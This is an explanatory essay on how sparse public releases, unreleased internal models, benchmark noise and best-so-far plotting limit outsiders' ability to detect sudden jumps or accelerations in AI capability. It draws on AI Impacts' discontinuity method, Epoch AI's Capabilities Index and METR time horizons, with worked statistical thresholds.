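# How sparse releases and unreleased models limit the detection of sudden jumps in AI capability

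## What counts as a jump, and what outsiders can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models all year round, and every few months one of them releases a model to the public. Researchers run the released models through standard tests, called benchmarks, and plot the scores against the release dates. Most claims that AI progress is smooth or that it has jumped rest on such plots, which have points only where a company chose to release a model. If a capability rose sharply inside a lab between two releases, could anyone outside tell?

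Outsiders usually cannot see a jump when it happens. They would see a higher score at the next release, but they would see the same score if the lab had improved its models a little every week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. As a remedy, it offers three kinds of figures, none of which is a dated capability score: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power.

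### Jumps and accelerations

A gain of five points on some test could be a month's ordinary progress or ten years' worth. AI Impacts, a research group that studied the history of technology for clues about AI, dealt with this by stating jumps in time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. For each new record in a series, the researchers estimate the rate of progress up to that point, work out how many years that rate would have needed to produce the new gain, and subtract the years that actually went by:

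discontinuity = (gain ÷ past rate) − time elapsed

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. An invention then takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at a hundred.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve that researchers assume past progress followed. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. AI Impacts therefore uses the word "robust" only for cases where a researcher judged that the new point clearly left an established trend. Two smaller rules also matter for AI. When the researchers know only that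 an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015. Similarly, a plot of released models dates any progress a lab has made since its previous release to the new release. The formula also subtracts elapsed time, so if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress overnight, its discontinuity is zero.

With this method, AI Impacts examined 38 trends that it had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 20 with at least one substantial discontinuity. Ten events, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was AlexNet,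 the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, for which the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare.

Nobody claims a ten-year jump for today's models either. The argument over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, is about whether it came some months early. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, a factor of about a billion. To make a ten-year jump, a lab whose best model could handle one-hour tasks would have to follow it with a model that handled tasks of half a million working years. When past progress is this fast, even a very large jump can fall short of ten years, so the absence of a ten-year jump is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any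 sense that matters to a rival lab or a regulator.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models from many labs on one scale and found the top ten within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year at the time, so the gap between the first and tenth models equaled four or five months of progress.

A jump raises the level of capability once and may leave the rate of progress unchanged, while an acceleration is a lasting rise in that rate. Suppose the frontier has been gaining 15 points a year and a new model lands 5 points above the trend line. If that was a pure jump, the best model a year later will still be about 5 points above the old line. If the rate has also doubled, it will be 20 points above. The two cases look identical on the day the new model appears, so AI Impacts researchers generally wait until the third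 data point, after two surprises in a row, to adopt a new, faster trend.

Discontinuities and changes in growth rate often occur together. Of the 38 historical trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity, though AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, sees both in the recent record of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

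To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and divide the later slope by the earlier one. In the historical scores, they found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. In simulated data with moderate noise, the procedure detected a real doubling of the slope within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, on average, and they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

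### Three scales

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR assembled tasks ranging from a few seconds' work to many hours' and, as the newsletter Understanding AI describes, hired programmers and timed them. It then has a model attempt the tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and finds the point where the curve crosses one half. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; the model may finish in minutes. Progress on this scale is multiplicative, so doublings are the natural unit. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

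The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. The difficulty it addresses is that benchmarks wear out. A test that separated the models of 2023 gives every model of 2026 nearly full marks, and few models have taken the same set of tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is

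1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Epoch AI's own illustration uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% as a model's capability goes from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Dates play no part in the fit, so a straight line of ECI against time is a finding rather than an assumption.

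Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models. If a model has several scores on one test, for example from different effort settings, only the highest counts. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Epoch AI reports that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A model's trend excess is its score minus the score that the preceding trend predicted for its date. At the later rate, one month of progress is 1.25 points, so a model with a trend excess of five points is four months early.

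The conversion looks more exact than the scores are. In one of the institute's datasets, which comes from Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Under the conversion, that interval is more than five months wide. Epoch AI also refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The time horizon isn't an independent check on the ECI, because METR's results are among the index's 59 inputs. They are a small share of those inputs, so agreement between the two measures is still evidence, though weaker than if they were independent.

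Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own index, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, combined with Epoch AI's public set. The internal tests let Anthropic score models that nobody outside can test, but they also prevent direct comparison between the AECI and the public ECI. In the formula behind the index, adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a factor and dividing the slopes by it. Two indexes therefore share a scale only if enough of the same models took the same tests in both. Here the overlap is sparse, so an AECI of 155 and an ECI of 155 have no fixed relation.

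It is safer to convert each excess into months at its own index's past rate, and compare the months, than to compare AECI points directly with ECI points. Anthropic's models had been gaining roughly 15 AECI points a year before Mythos Preview, and the public frontier has been gaining roughly 15 ECI points a year. The rates look alike, but the first follows a single company on mostly private tests, while the second follows the best model from anyone.

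### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The standard measure at this stage is the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Engineers also periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. The loss and the checkpoint tests together form the densest record of rising capability that exists, and outsiders ordinarily see none of it. In November 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve from GPT-3.5 onwards, and Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

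Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results, to teach it to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. This stage produces its own checkpoints, which outsiders do not see either. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. This seriously limits loss curves as evidence about jumps. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. If those changes caused the speed-up, a published loss curve could have stayed smooth while capability growth accelerated.

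Staff begin to use a model in their own work when training ends, or somewhat before. It is then an internal model, and the release lag is the time from this point to public release. The lab already has full benchmark results, but outsiders see them only if the lab shares them or gives someone access. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, identifies three internal models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026, none of which the company had released by early December. METR also saw internal scores for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

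Even a few data points from internal models can change how the public ones are interpreted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that including the internal models rules out that interpretation and makes the record look like an acceleration.

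Some models are next opened only to selected customers or testers, and the first outside score often appears during this period. Epoch AI and METR both tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to the *Epoch AI* page of the same online notes. The lab may also publish its own results then, in the document of test findings that accompanies a new model. A model can therefore have a public score before the public can use it, and an analyst has to decide which date to plot.

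Once a model is public, anyone can test it, and independent scores accumulate over the following days and weeks. A model gets an ECI score only once it has at least four usable benchmark results. Very strong models are harder to measure because most existing tests are too easy for them. Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index, for example, had wide error bars because there were too few benchmarks at its level. If a lab replaces an internal model with a better one before release, the older model never appears on the public plot.

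## What a gap between two releases can and cannot reveal

Suppose a company releases one model in January and a better one in July, and nobody outside sees anything in between. Call the two scores y₁ and y₂, the time between the releases D, and the rate at which scores had been rising before January r. At that rate the second model should score rD points more than the first. The excess is whatever it gained beyond that:

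excess = (y₂ − y₁) − rD

Dividing the excess by the past rate, r, converts it from points to time, which gives AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity. In a hypothetical example, the January model scores 150, the July model scores 162.5, and the past rate is 15 points a year. Half a year at that rate would add 7.5 points. The actual gain is 12.5, so the excess is 5 points, or four months of progress.

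The pair of scores does establish something. Progress between January and July averaged 25 points a year, so at some moment in those six months it must have run faster than 15. But the scores don't reveal when, or how suddenly. Any path that starts at 150, ends at 162.5 and never falls will fit them. Here are three, all invented:

| Date | Steady progress at 25 points a year | Ordinary progress plus a 5-point jump on April 1 | No progress until June, then a burst |
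| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| March 1 | 154.2 | 152.5 | 150 |
| May 1 | 158.3 | 160 | 150 |
| July 1 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 162.5 |

An outsider sees only the top and bottom rows, which are identical across the three columns. The largest one-day jump that fits them is the entire 12.5 points, and the smallest is zero. The excess of 5 is a net figure for the whole gap, so it may not equal the size of any jump within it. An excess of zero doesn't rule out a jump either, because a stall before the jump can cancel it out.

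The excess also depends on the past rate, which analysts can disagree about. Epoch AI, using data from September 1, 2026, puts progress at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024, with an ECI of 136.6, and o1 on December 17, with an ECI of 142.7. o1 reached its score two months earlier than expected at 14 points a year, but about nine months earlier than expected at 6 points a year.

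### Smeared jumps and false staircases

When people join the dots on a plot with straight lines, any jump inside a gap becomes a slope. This smearing error adds J/D to the apparent rate of progress for a jump of J points in a gap of length D. With releases a month apart, a 5-point jump adds 60 points a year to the slope and looks like a sudden jump. With releases a year apart, it adds only 5 points a year and looks like a moderately good year.

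The other common way to draw the plot is to carry the best released score forward until a better model comes out. This produces the staircase error, in which the plot shows flat stretches and vertical steps even if the labs were improving their models every week. When Epoch AI examined in April 2026 whether progress had sped up, it prepared its data in four ways, including these two, and its main conclusions held in all of them. This is reassuring about the rate over several years, but no way of drawing the line can recover what happened inside a single gap.

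Steady progress can easily look like a leap, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 show. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Someone who had used only those three models would have seen two enormous leaps. But a 25-fold gain is a little under five doublings, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the time horizon doubled about every six months. METR had measured a doubling about every seven months before 2024 and about every four months after that. Epoch AI judges both leaps consistent with the long-run trend.

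GPT-5 looks like a small step when the intermediate models are included. OpenAI had released o3-pro, with an ECI of 147.5, only 58 days before GPT-5, which scored 150. At 14 points a year, 58 days of progress would add 2.2 points, so GPT-5 was about a quarter of a point above the trend, or one week's progress. The newsletter Interconnects, in *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, attributed the impression of a slowdown at the time to companies releasing models so often that each step was smaller.

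A flat stretch on the plot can be just as misleading. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus took the lead by 0.3 points at the end of February 2024. A plot of the best score shows almost a year without progress, and it would look the same whether nothing had improved or nobody had released the improvements. Measurement error may also have contributed, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

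Gaps in older records cause the same problem. In AI Impacts' data on cotton gins, two inventions, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. The researchers suspect that these jumps could easily come from their own ignorance of early gins. Under their rules, they do not consider a point for a jump when they expect that earlier data are missing, because even a dramatic result would be uninformative.

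A sparse fossil record can make a sudden extinction look gradual, which paleontologists call the Signor-Lipps effect. In *Sampling bias, gradual extinction patterns, and catastrophes in the fossil record* (1982), Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that the last fossil found of a species is unlikely to come from the last animal that lived, and for a rare species it may be far older. If a catastrophe kills a hundred species at once, their last known fossils will lie scattered through the layers below, and the species will seem to have died out one after another. Later statistical tests of whether a group of species vanished together allow for this effect. In *Sudden, Gradual, or Stepwise?*, Wang (2002) wanted to test other patterns too, such as gradual extinction. Testing these alternatives also matters for AI, because a sparse record that fits a sudden change may fit a gradual one equally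 well.

### How large an excess has to be

All of this would hold even if the scores were perfectly accurate, but they also contain error. Running the same model on the same tests twice gives slightly different results, and choosing different tests changes the score further. Let s be the standard deviation of this error, roughly how far a single score tends to fall from the model's true level.

Doctors have the same problem when they want to know whether a patient has improved. *Statistics Notes* (1996), a short explainer in the *British Medical Journal*, uses readings from 20 schoolchildren who each blew into a lung-function meter four times. The first child's readings were 190, 220, 200 and 200 liters a minute. Across all the children, the standard deviation of repeated readings from the same child was 21.5 liters a minute, which means that two readings from the same child should differ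 by less than 60 about 95% of the time. A child's reading may therefore rise by 50 even if the child's lungs have not changed.

The figure of 60 is 2.77 times s. Both readings contain error, and as the lecture notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* explain, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two error variances. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the difference has a variance of 2s² and a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. About 95% of errors fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. That gives

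threshold = 1.96 × 1.41 × s ≈ 2.77s

The same threshold applies to the excess between two models if the past rate is known exactly, because subtracting rD then shifts the difference by a fixed amount and adds no error.

If r were 15 points a year and s were 1.5 points (invented numbers), the threshold would be about 4.2 points, or 3.3 months of progress. The four-month excess in the January-to-July example would just exceed it, but a two-month excess would be indistinguishable from luck. Even a true excess of exactly 4.2 points would be missed half the time because of measurement error. For an 80% chance of detection, the true excess would have to be about 5.9 points, or nearly five months of progress.

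Uncertainty about the past rate of improvement raises the threshold for detecting a jump, especially when the gap between releases is long. Suppose the estimated rate of 15 points a year has a standard deviation of 2 points a year. The threshold then rises from 4.2 to 4.3 points for a three-month gap, and to 5.7 points for a one-year gap.

Real scores are somewhat noisier than the invented ones. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a 90% interval from about 159 to 165. If the errors follow a bell curve, s is about 1.8 and the threshold is 5 points, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. That threshold may be too high for two models released close together, because some of the uncertainty at 160 probably comes from how far the scale stretches beyond its two fixed points, the higher of which is GPT-5 at 150. An error of that kind would move neighboring models up or down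 together.

Epoch AI's list of record holders among reasoning models has 13 models, and so 12 gaps, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Measured against a trend of 14 points a year, the largest excess is the 2.3 points between o1-mini and o1, well short of either threshold. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it looks, because Epoch AI fitted the rate of 14 to these same models, so their excesses were bound to be small on average. The list also doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the current argument is about.

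Checking more gaps also makes a false alarm more likely. Even without a jump, error alone pushes the excess above the threshold in one gap out of 40. Over 12 gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in four.

Epoch AI judges surprise against a fitted trend rather than by comparing two scores. For the first week of December 2026, its trend line is at 168.8, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record holder runs from 165.2 to 175.0. To exceed that range, a new model would have to beat the trend line by more than six points, or over five months of progress.

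### What closer sampling buys

The threshold of 2.77s does not depend on the gap length D. If a lab released a model every month instead of every six months, each pair of neighboring scores would have as much error as before, so an excess would still have to reach 4.2 points to stand out. Ordinary progress in a month would be only 1.25 points, less than the error in a single score.

More frequent scores help to date a change. If the lab in the January-to-July example had published a score on the first of every month, a 5-point jump in the middle of a month would have made that month's gain 6.25 points instead of 1.25. The excess of 5 would exceed the threshold, and outsiders could date the jump to within a month. If progress had instead been steady at 25 points a year, every monthly gain would have been about 2.1 points, an excess of 0.8, and no single month would stand out. The total excess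 over six months would be 5 points in both cases. Monthly scores could therefore distinguish two of the histories in the table that the original pair of scores cannot.

They also limit how much a stall can hide. If a lab makes no progress for almost the whole gap and then jumps, ordinary progress for the period, rD, cancels part of the jump. The largest jump that could escape notice is therefore rD + 2.77s. With the same invented values of 15 points a year and an error of 1.5, the limits are:

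| Time between releases | Detectable excess (points) | Largest jump a stall could hide (points) | The same jump in months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 4.2 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| 3 months | 4.2 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The last column never drops below 3.3 months, however often the lab releases. Analysts could detect smaller jumps by reducing the error, for example by averaging scores. Suppose they have four scores from before a suspected jump and four from after it, each corrected for ordinary progress. The error in the difference between the two averages is half as large as with one score on each side, so the threshold falls to 2.1 points, or 1.7 months. To detect a one-month jump, they would need about a dozen scores on each side. In the lung-function study, the researchers used the mean of each child's last three readings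 for the same reason.

Averaging works only if the errors are independent, so repeating a test will not remove a flaw in the test itself. The lecture notes distinguish between repeatability, the variation one operator gets in one laboratory, and reproducibility, the variation between operators in different laboratories. AI scores contain both kinds of variation. Ho and colleagues point out that the benchmark results Epoch AI gathers from outside generally don't use the same scaffold (the software that runs a model through a task) for different models, so two models can differ in score because different people tested them.

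Ho and colleagues' simulations suggest that noise affects how long an acceleration takes to detect more than the size of the acceleration does. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made accelerations take 4.1 times as long to detect on average, while a quadrupling of the rate took only slightly less time to detect than a doubling. An acceleration that affected every model was 27% faster to detect than one that affected a quarter of them. On a fixed budget, better tests of the models already released could help more than a few extra releases, though the best sampling schedule depends on which claim the scores are used to test.

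None of these limits would hide a jump of at least ten years' progress, the scale that AI Impacts calls substantial. At 15 points a year, ten years of progress is 150 points. With annual releases, the new model would gain at least 150 points where a year's ordinary progress is 15, and the threshold is 4.2. Even if the lab had stalled for the whole year before the jump, that would cancel only 15 of the 150 points. The ECI rose by only about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model 150 points above its predecessor would get nearly full marks on every benchmark that could measure the predecessor. Outsiders would notice the jump at once, but they could not measure its size until someone built harder tests. Annual releases are therefore frequent enough to rule out a jump of ten years, though not one of six months or a year.

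### Telling a jump from an acceleration

A new model can clear the threshold for different reasons. When Claude Mythos Preview looked well ahead of trend on Anthropic's index in spring 2026, Benjamin Todd listed four possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The result might be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after falling behind. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power on this one model, which would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster. The models might be acquiring general skills that make each further improvement easier. Or AI might be making Anthropic's own researchers much faster.

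All four explanations fit a single high score, but they imply different scores for the next models. If the score was a fluke, later scores should return to near the old trend line. If it came from a one-time increase in computing power, later models should at first score above that line, but the distance should not widen. Under either of the other explanations, the distance should keep growing. Todd thought the first two more plausible and noted that a single data point has very little effect on the best estimate of the trend. He proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also scored above the trend.

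How long this takes again depends on the error. If the rate has doubled from 15 points a year to 30, the excess has to grow by more than the 4.2-point threshold, which takes 3.3 months from the first surprising release. If the rate has risen only to 22.5 points a year, it takes 6.7 months. The record holders on Epoch AI's list came out 53 days apart on average, so an analyst would have to wait for about two more records in the first case and four in the second.

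Some methods require later releases before they can identify a break in a trend. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares the judgment of AI systems and human experts about research experiments, looks for breaks only at release dates that leave at least three models on each side. It places its break at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the rule could not have identified that break until at least two more frontier models had come out. The researchers also let the break date vary across 1,000 resampled versions of the data when estimating the rates of progress before and after it, so those estimates reflect uncertainty about when the trend changed.

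Later releases can establish the new trend, but even a perfect record of them cannot show how much of an excess came at once. The invented model had an excess of 5 points in July. Suppose later releases prove that the new rate is 30 points a year. If the rate doubled on March 1, four months at the faster pace account for all 5 points and there was no jump. If it doubled on the day of release, the jump was the full 5 points. If it doubled on May 1, acceleration and a jump each account for half. Only a measurement from inside the gap can distinguish these cases.

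The arrival of reasoning models is the best-documented case. Labs kept releasing models of the older kind until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so for several months both kinds came out side by side and Epoch AI could fit a line to each. On September 12, 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference is about nine months of progress at the older models' rate. Without this unusual overlap, analysts would have had to guess where the older models' line would have gone.

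That estimate rests on 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 of the older kind. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that this two-line fit gave the best predictions across three measures of capability. But on any single measure, several other upward-bending curves also did well, including some with no break. Nineteen months after o1-mini's release, Epoch AI still could not determine a precise growth rate.

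## How release frequency and best-so-far records change the fitted trend

The 23 models behind those two lines are a small selection. By September 1, 2026, Epoch AI had scored 58 models released that year, and only four had set a record. The published growth rate of 14 points a year excludes the other 54.

Analysts usually build such a trend in three steps. They score the released models on one scale, keep only the models that beat every earlier one, and draw a straight line through what remains by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If t is a model's release date, y is its score, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two, then

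slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

For Epoch AI's 13 reasoning models, the formula gives 14.2 points a year. Each model counts once, whether it held the lead for two weeks or three months, so periods with many records have more weight. If capability rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, a line fitted to quarterly scores has a slope of 15 points a year. If labs release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second, a line fitted to the models' scores has a slope of 15.7, because 12 of the 15 points come from the faster year.

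A model at either end of the series also affects the slope more than one in the middle. The effect is small in Epoch AI's data, where the slope is 13.9 without o1-mini, the earliest of the 13 models, and 14.0 without Claude Fable 5, the latest.

### How often labs release

Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted the flagship text and reasoning models of seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot), starting with GPT-4:

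| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | 8 |

Any one lab releases flagship models much less often than the field as a whole. Between January 1 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic released eight and OpenAI six, an average of one every 19 days for the two combined, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more flagships, so the average gap across all twelve companies was a little over six days.

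The trend in these counts depends on which models people call flagships. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted about 20 new models a month from the major labs, with no upward trend since November 2025. The count comes from the catalog of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On that company's index, gains of three points or more came about every three and a half months.

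Records are also much rarer than releases. The lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

### Flat stretches and lucky scores

More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster. A staircase plot, which holds each best score until the next record, falls behind the labs' true level between releases. If that level rises 15 points a year, the plot is on average 3.75 points too low when releases are six months apart and 0.6 points too low when they are one month apart. If the labs move from six-month to monthly releases over two years, the plot therefore rises an extra 3.1 points, or about 1.6 points a year.

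An analyst who keeps only the record-setting models avoids this problem but loses the periods without a new record. Between June 9 and September 1, 2026, companies released 20 models that Epoch AI scored, and none beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. Those twelve weeks add no data to the fit, so the fitted line ends on June 9. This makes little difference to the long-run rate. A line through daily best scores rises 14.7 points a year if the series ends on June 9 and 14.5 if it runs to September 1.

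Over a single year, the choice of end date matters much more. The record rose by 15.4 points in the year to June 9 but by only 12.5 in the year to September 1. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the one-year gain rose to 16 points. Epoch AI's refitting of the index may account for up to about a point of that gain, since GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161.1 to 162 between the two sets of scores. Epoch AI's trend line was at 165.3 on September 3, so Astra was almost exactly on trend after a flat summer.

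METR's scale is even more sensitive to the choice of period. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone, which is the difference between eightfold and sixteenfold growth in a year. METR's original suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 rested on only six models. The trend also depends on the success rate used. A reader commented on the essay that the length of task models complete 80% of the time, rather than half, seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly, and then return to its earlier slope after o3.

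A best-so-far record is also biased toward lucky scores. Suppose several models are equally capable and their scores have the same invented error as before, 1.5 points. On average, the higher of two scores will be 0.8 points above the true level, the highest of five 1.7 points, and the highest of twenty 2.8 points. A constant bias would not change the slope, but if the number of models rose from two to twenty over two years, the growing bias would add about one point a year to the trend. Real models are rarely equally capable, so the true effect is probably smaller.

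Luck can inflate record scores, and companies can inflate them further by choosing which results to publish. In *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. It limits the effect by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

When two models' scores are close, a refit can change which one holds the record. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's July analysis of GPT-4's long lead, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so Fable 5 was not a record holder. By September 1, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead.

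Refitting also makes it risky to compare a new score with an old trend line. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's scores, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, which would be five to six points above the September trend line, or about five months early. But the same chart puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September data, so the scale has shifted by several points in at least one place. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. An analyst would have to refit the line to the new scores before deciding how early Fable 5.2 was.

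### Pooling several labs

Combining the labs' scores into one record makes progress look smoother. If capability rises 15 points a year and one lab releases a model every six months, its scores rise in steps of 7.5 points. If five equally good labs each release every six months, evenly staggered, a new model comes out about every five weeks and the combined record rises in steps of 1.5 points. Each lab's scores still rise in steps of 7.5 points, and the rate of progress is the same.

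The real record behaves in much the same way. Among reasoning models, it typically rises by about two points at a time, but individual labs have made much larger gains. Google's best score rose from 136.2 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in January 2025 to 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro ten weeks later. Progress at 14 points a year would have given a gain of 2.7 points over that time, not 8.4. The pooled record rose by only 2.0 points with that release, because OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.7. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro raised Google's best by another 7.2 points and the pooled record by 2.8. Google's second gain came after five and a half months, in which ordinary progress would have given 6.4 points, so the long wait explains most of it.

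Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 on May 28, 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 twelve days later. This raised Anthropic's best score by 4.8 points, or four months of progress, but the pooled record by only 0.8. Opus and Fable are separate product lines, so the difference shouldn't be read as twelve days' work. Still, it shows how much one lab's record can move without a visible break in the pooled record, since a lab behind the leader can make a large jump and only draw level.

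Pooling can also create an acceleration. If lab A starts at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while lab B starts at 145 and gains 20, lab B takes the lead after six months. The pooled record then starts rising twice as fast, although neither lab has sped up. When each lab improves at a constant rate, the pooled record can speed up but never slow down.

In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pooled record has misled people about when progress sped up. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and nostalgebraist suspects that the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models caused both accelerations.

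Epoch AI's September data fit the first half of this account well. Of the 13 reasoning models that set records, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so the pooled line is mostly OpenAI's. The size of Anthropic's later speed-up is much less certain. Its best score rose at about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and at 16 points a year from then to Opus 4.8. Extending the second period by twelve days to include Fable 5 raises its rate to 22 points a year, so adding one model changes the estimated speed-up from about a quarter to about three quarters. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up also draw on unreleased models, which is one way around this problem.

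### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI's report of April 2026 is the most thorough test of whether these effects could explain the apparent speed-up. It used four measures of capability. Two were the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and METR's time horizon, plotted on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling makes a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two itself. One combined several mathematics tests, from school competition problems to research-level questions, and the other used WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write working machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

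Epoch AI then prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

| Preparation | What it keeps | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best on release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | The default, used in earlier studies |
| Named releases | The main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those that set no record | Counting only the successes |
| Daily best | The best score so far on each day | Giving busy periods extra weight |
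| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records, read off each day | Mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress |

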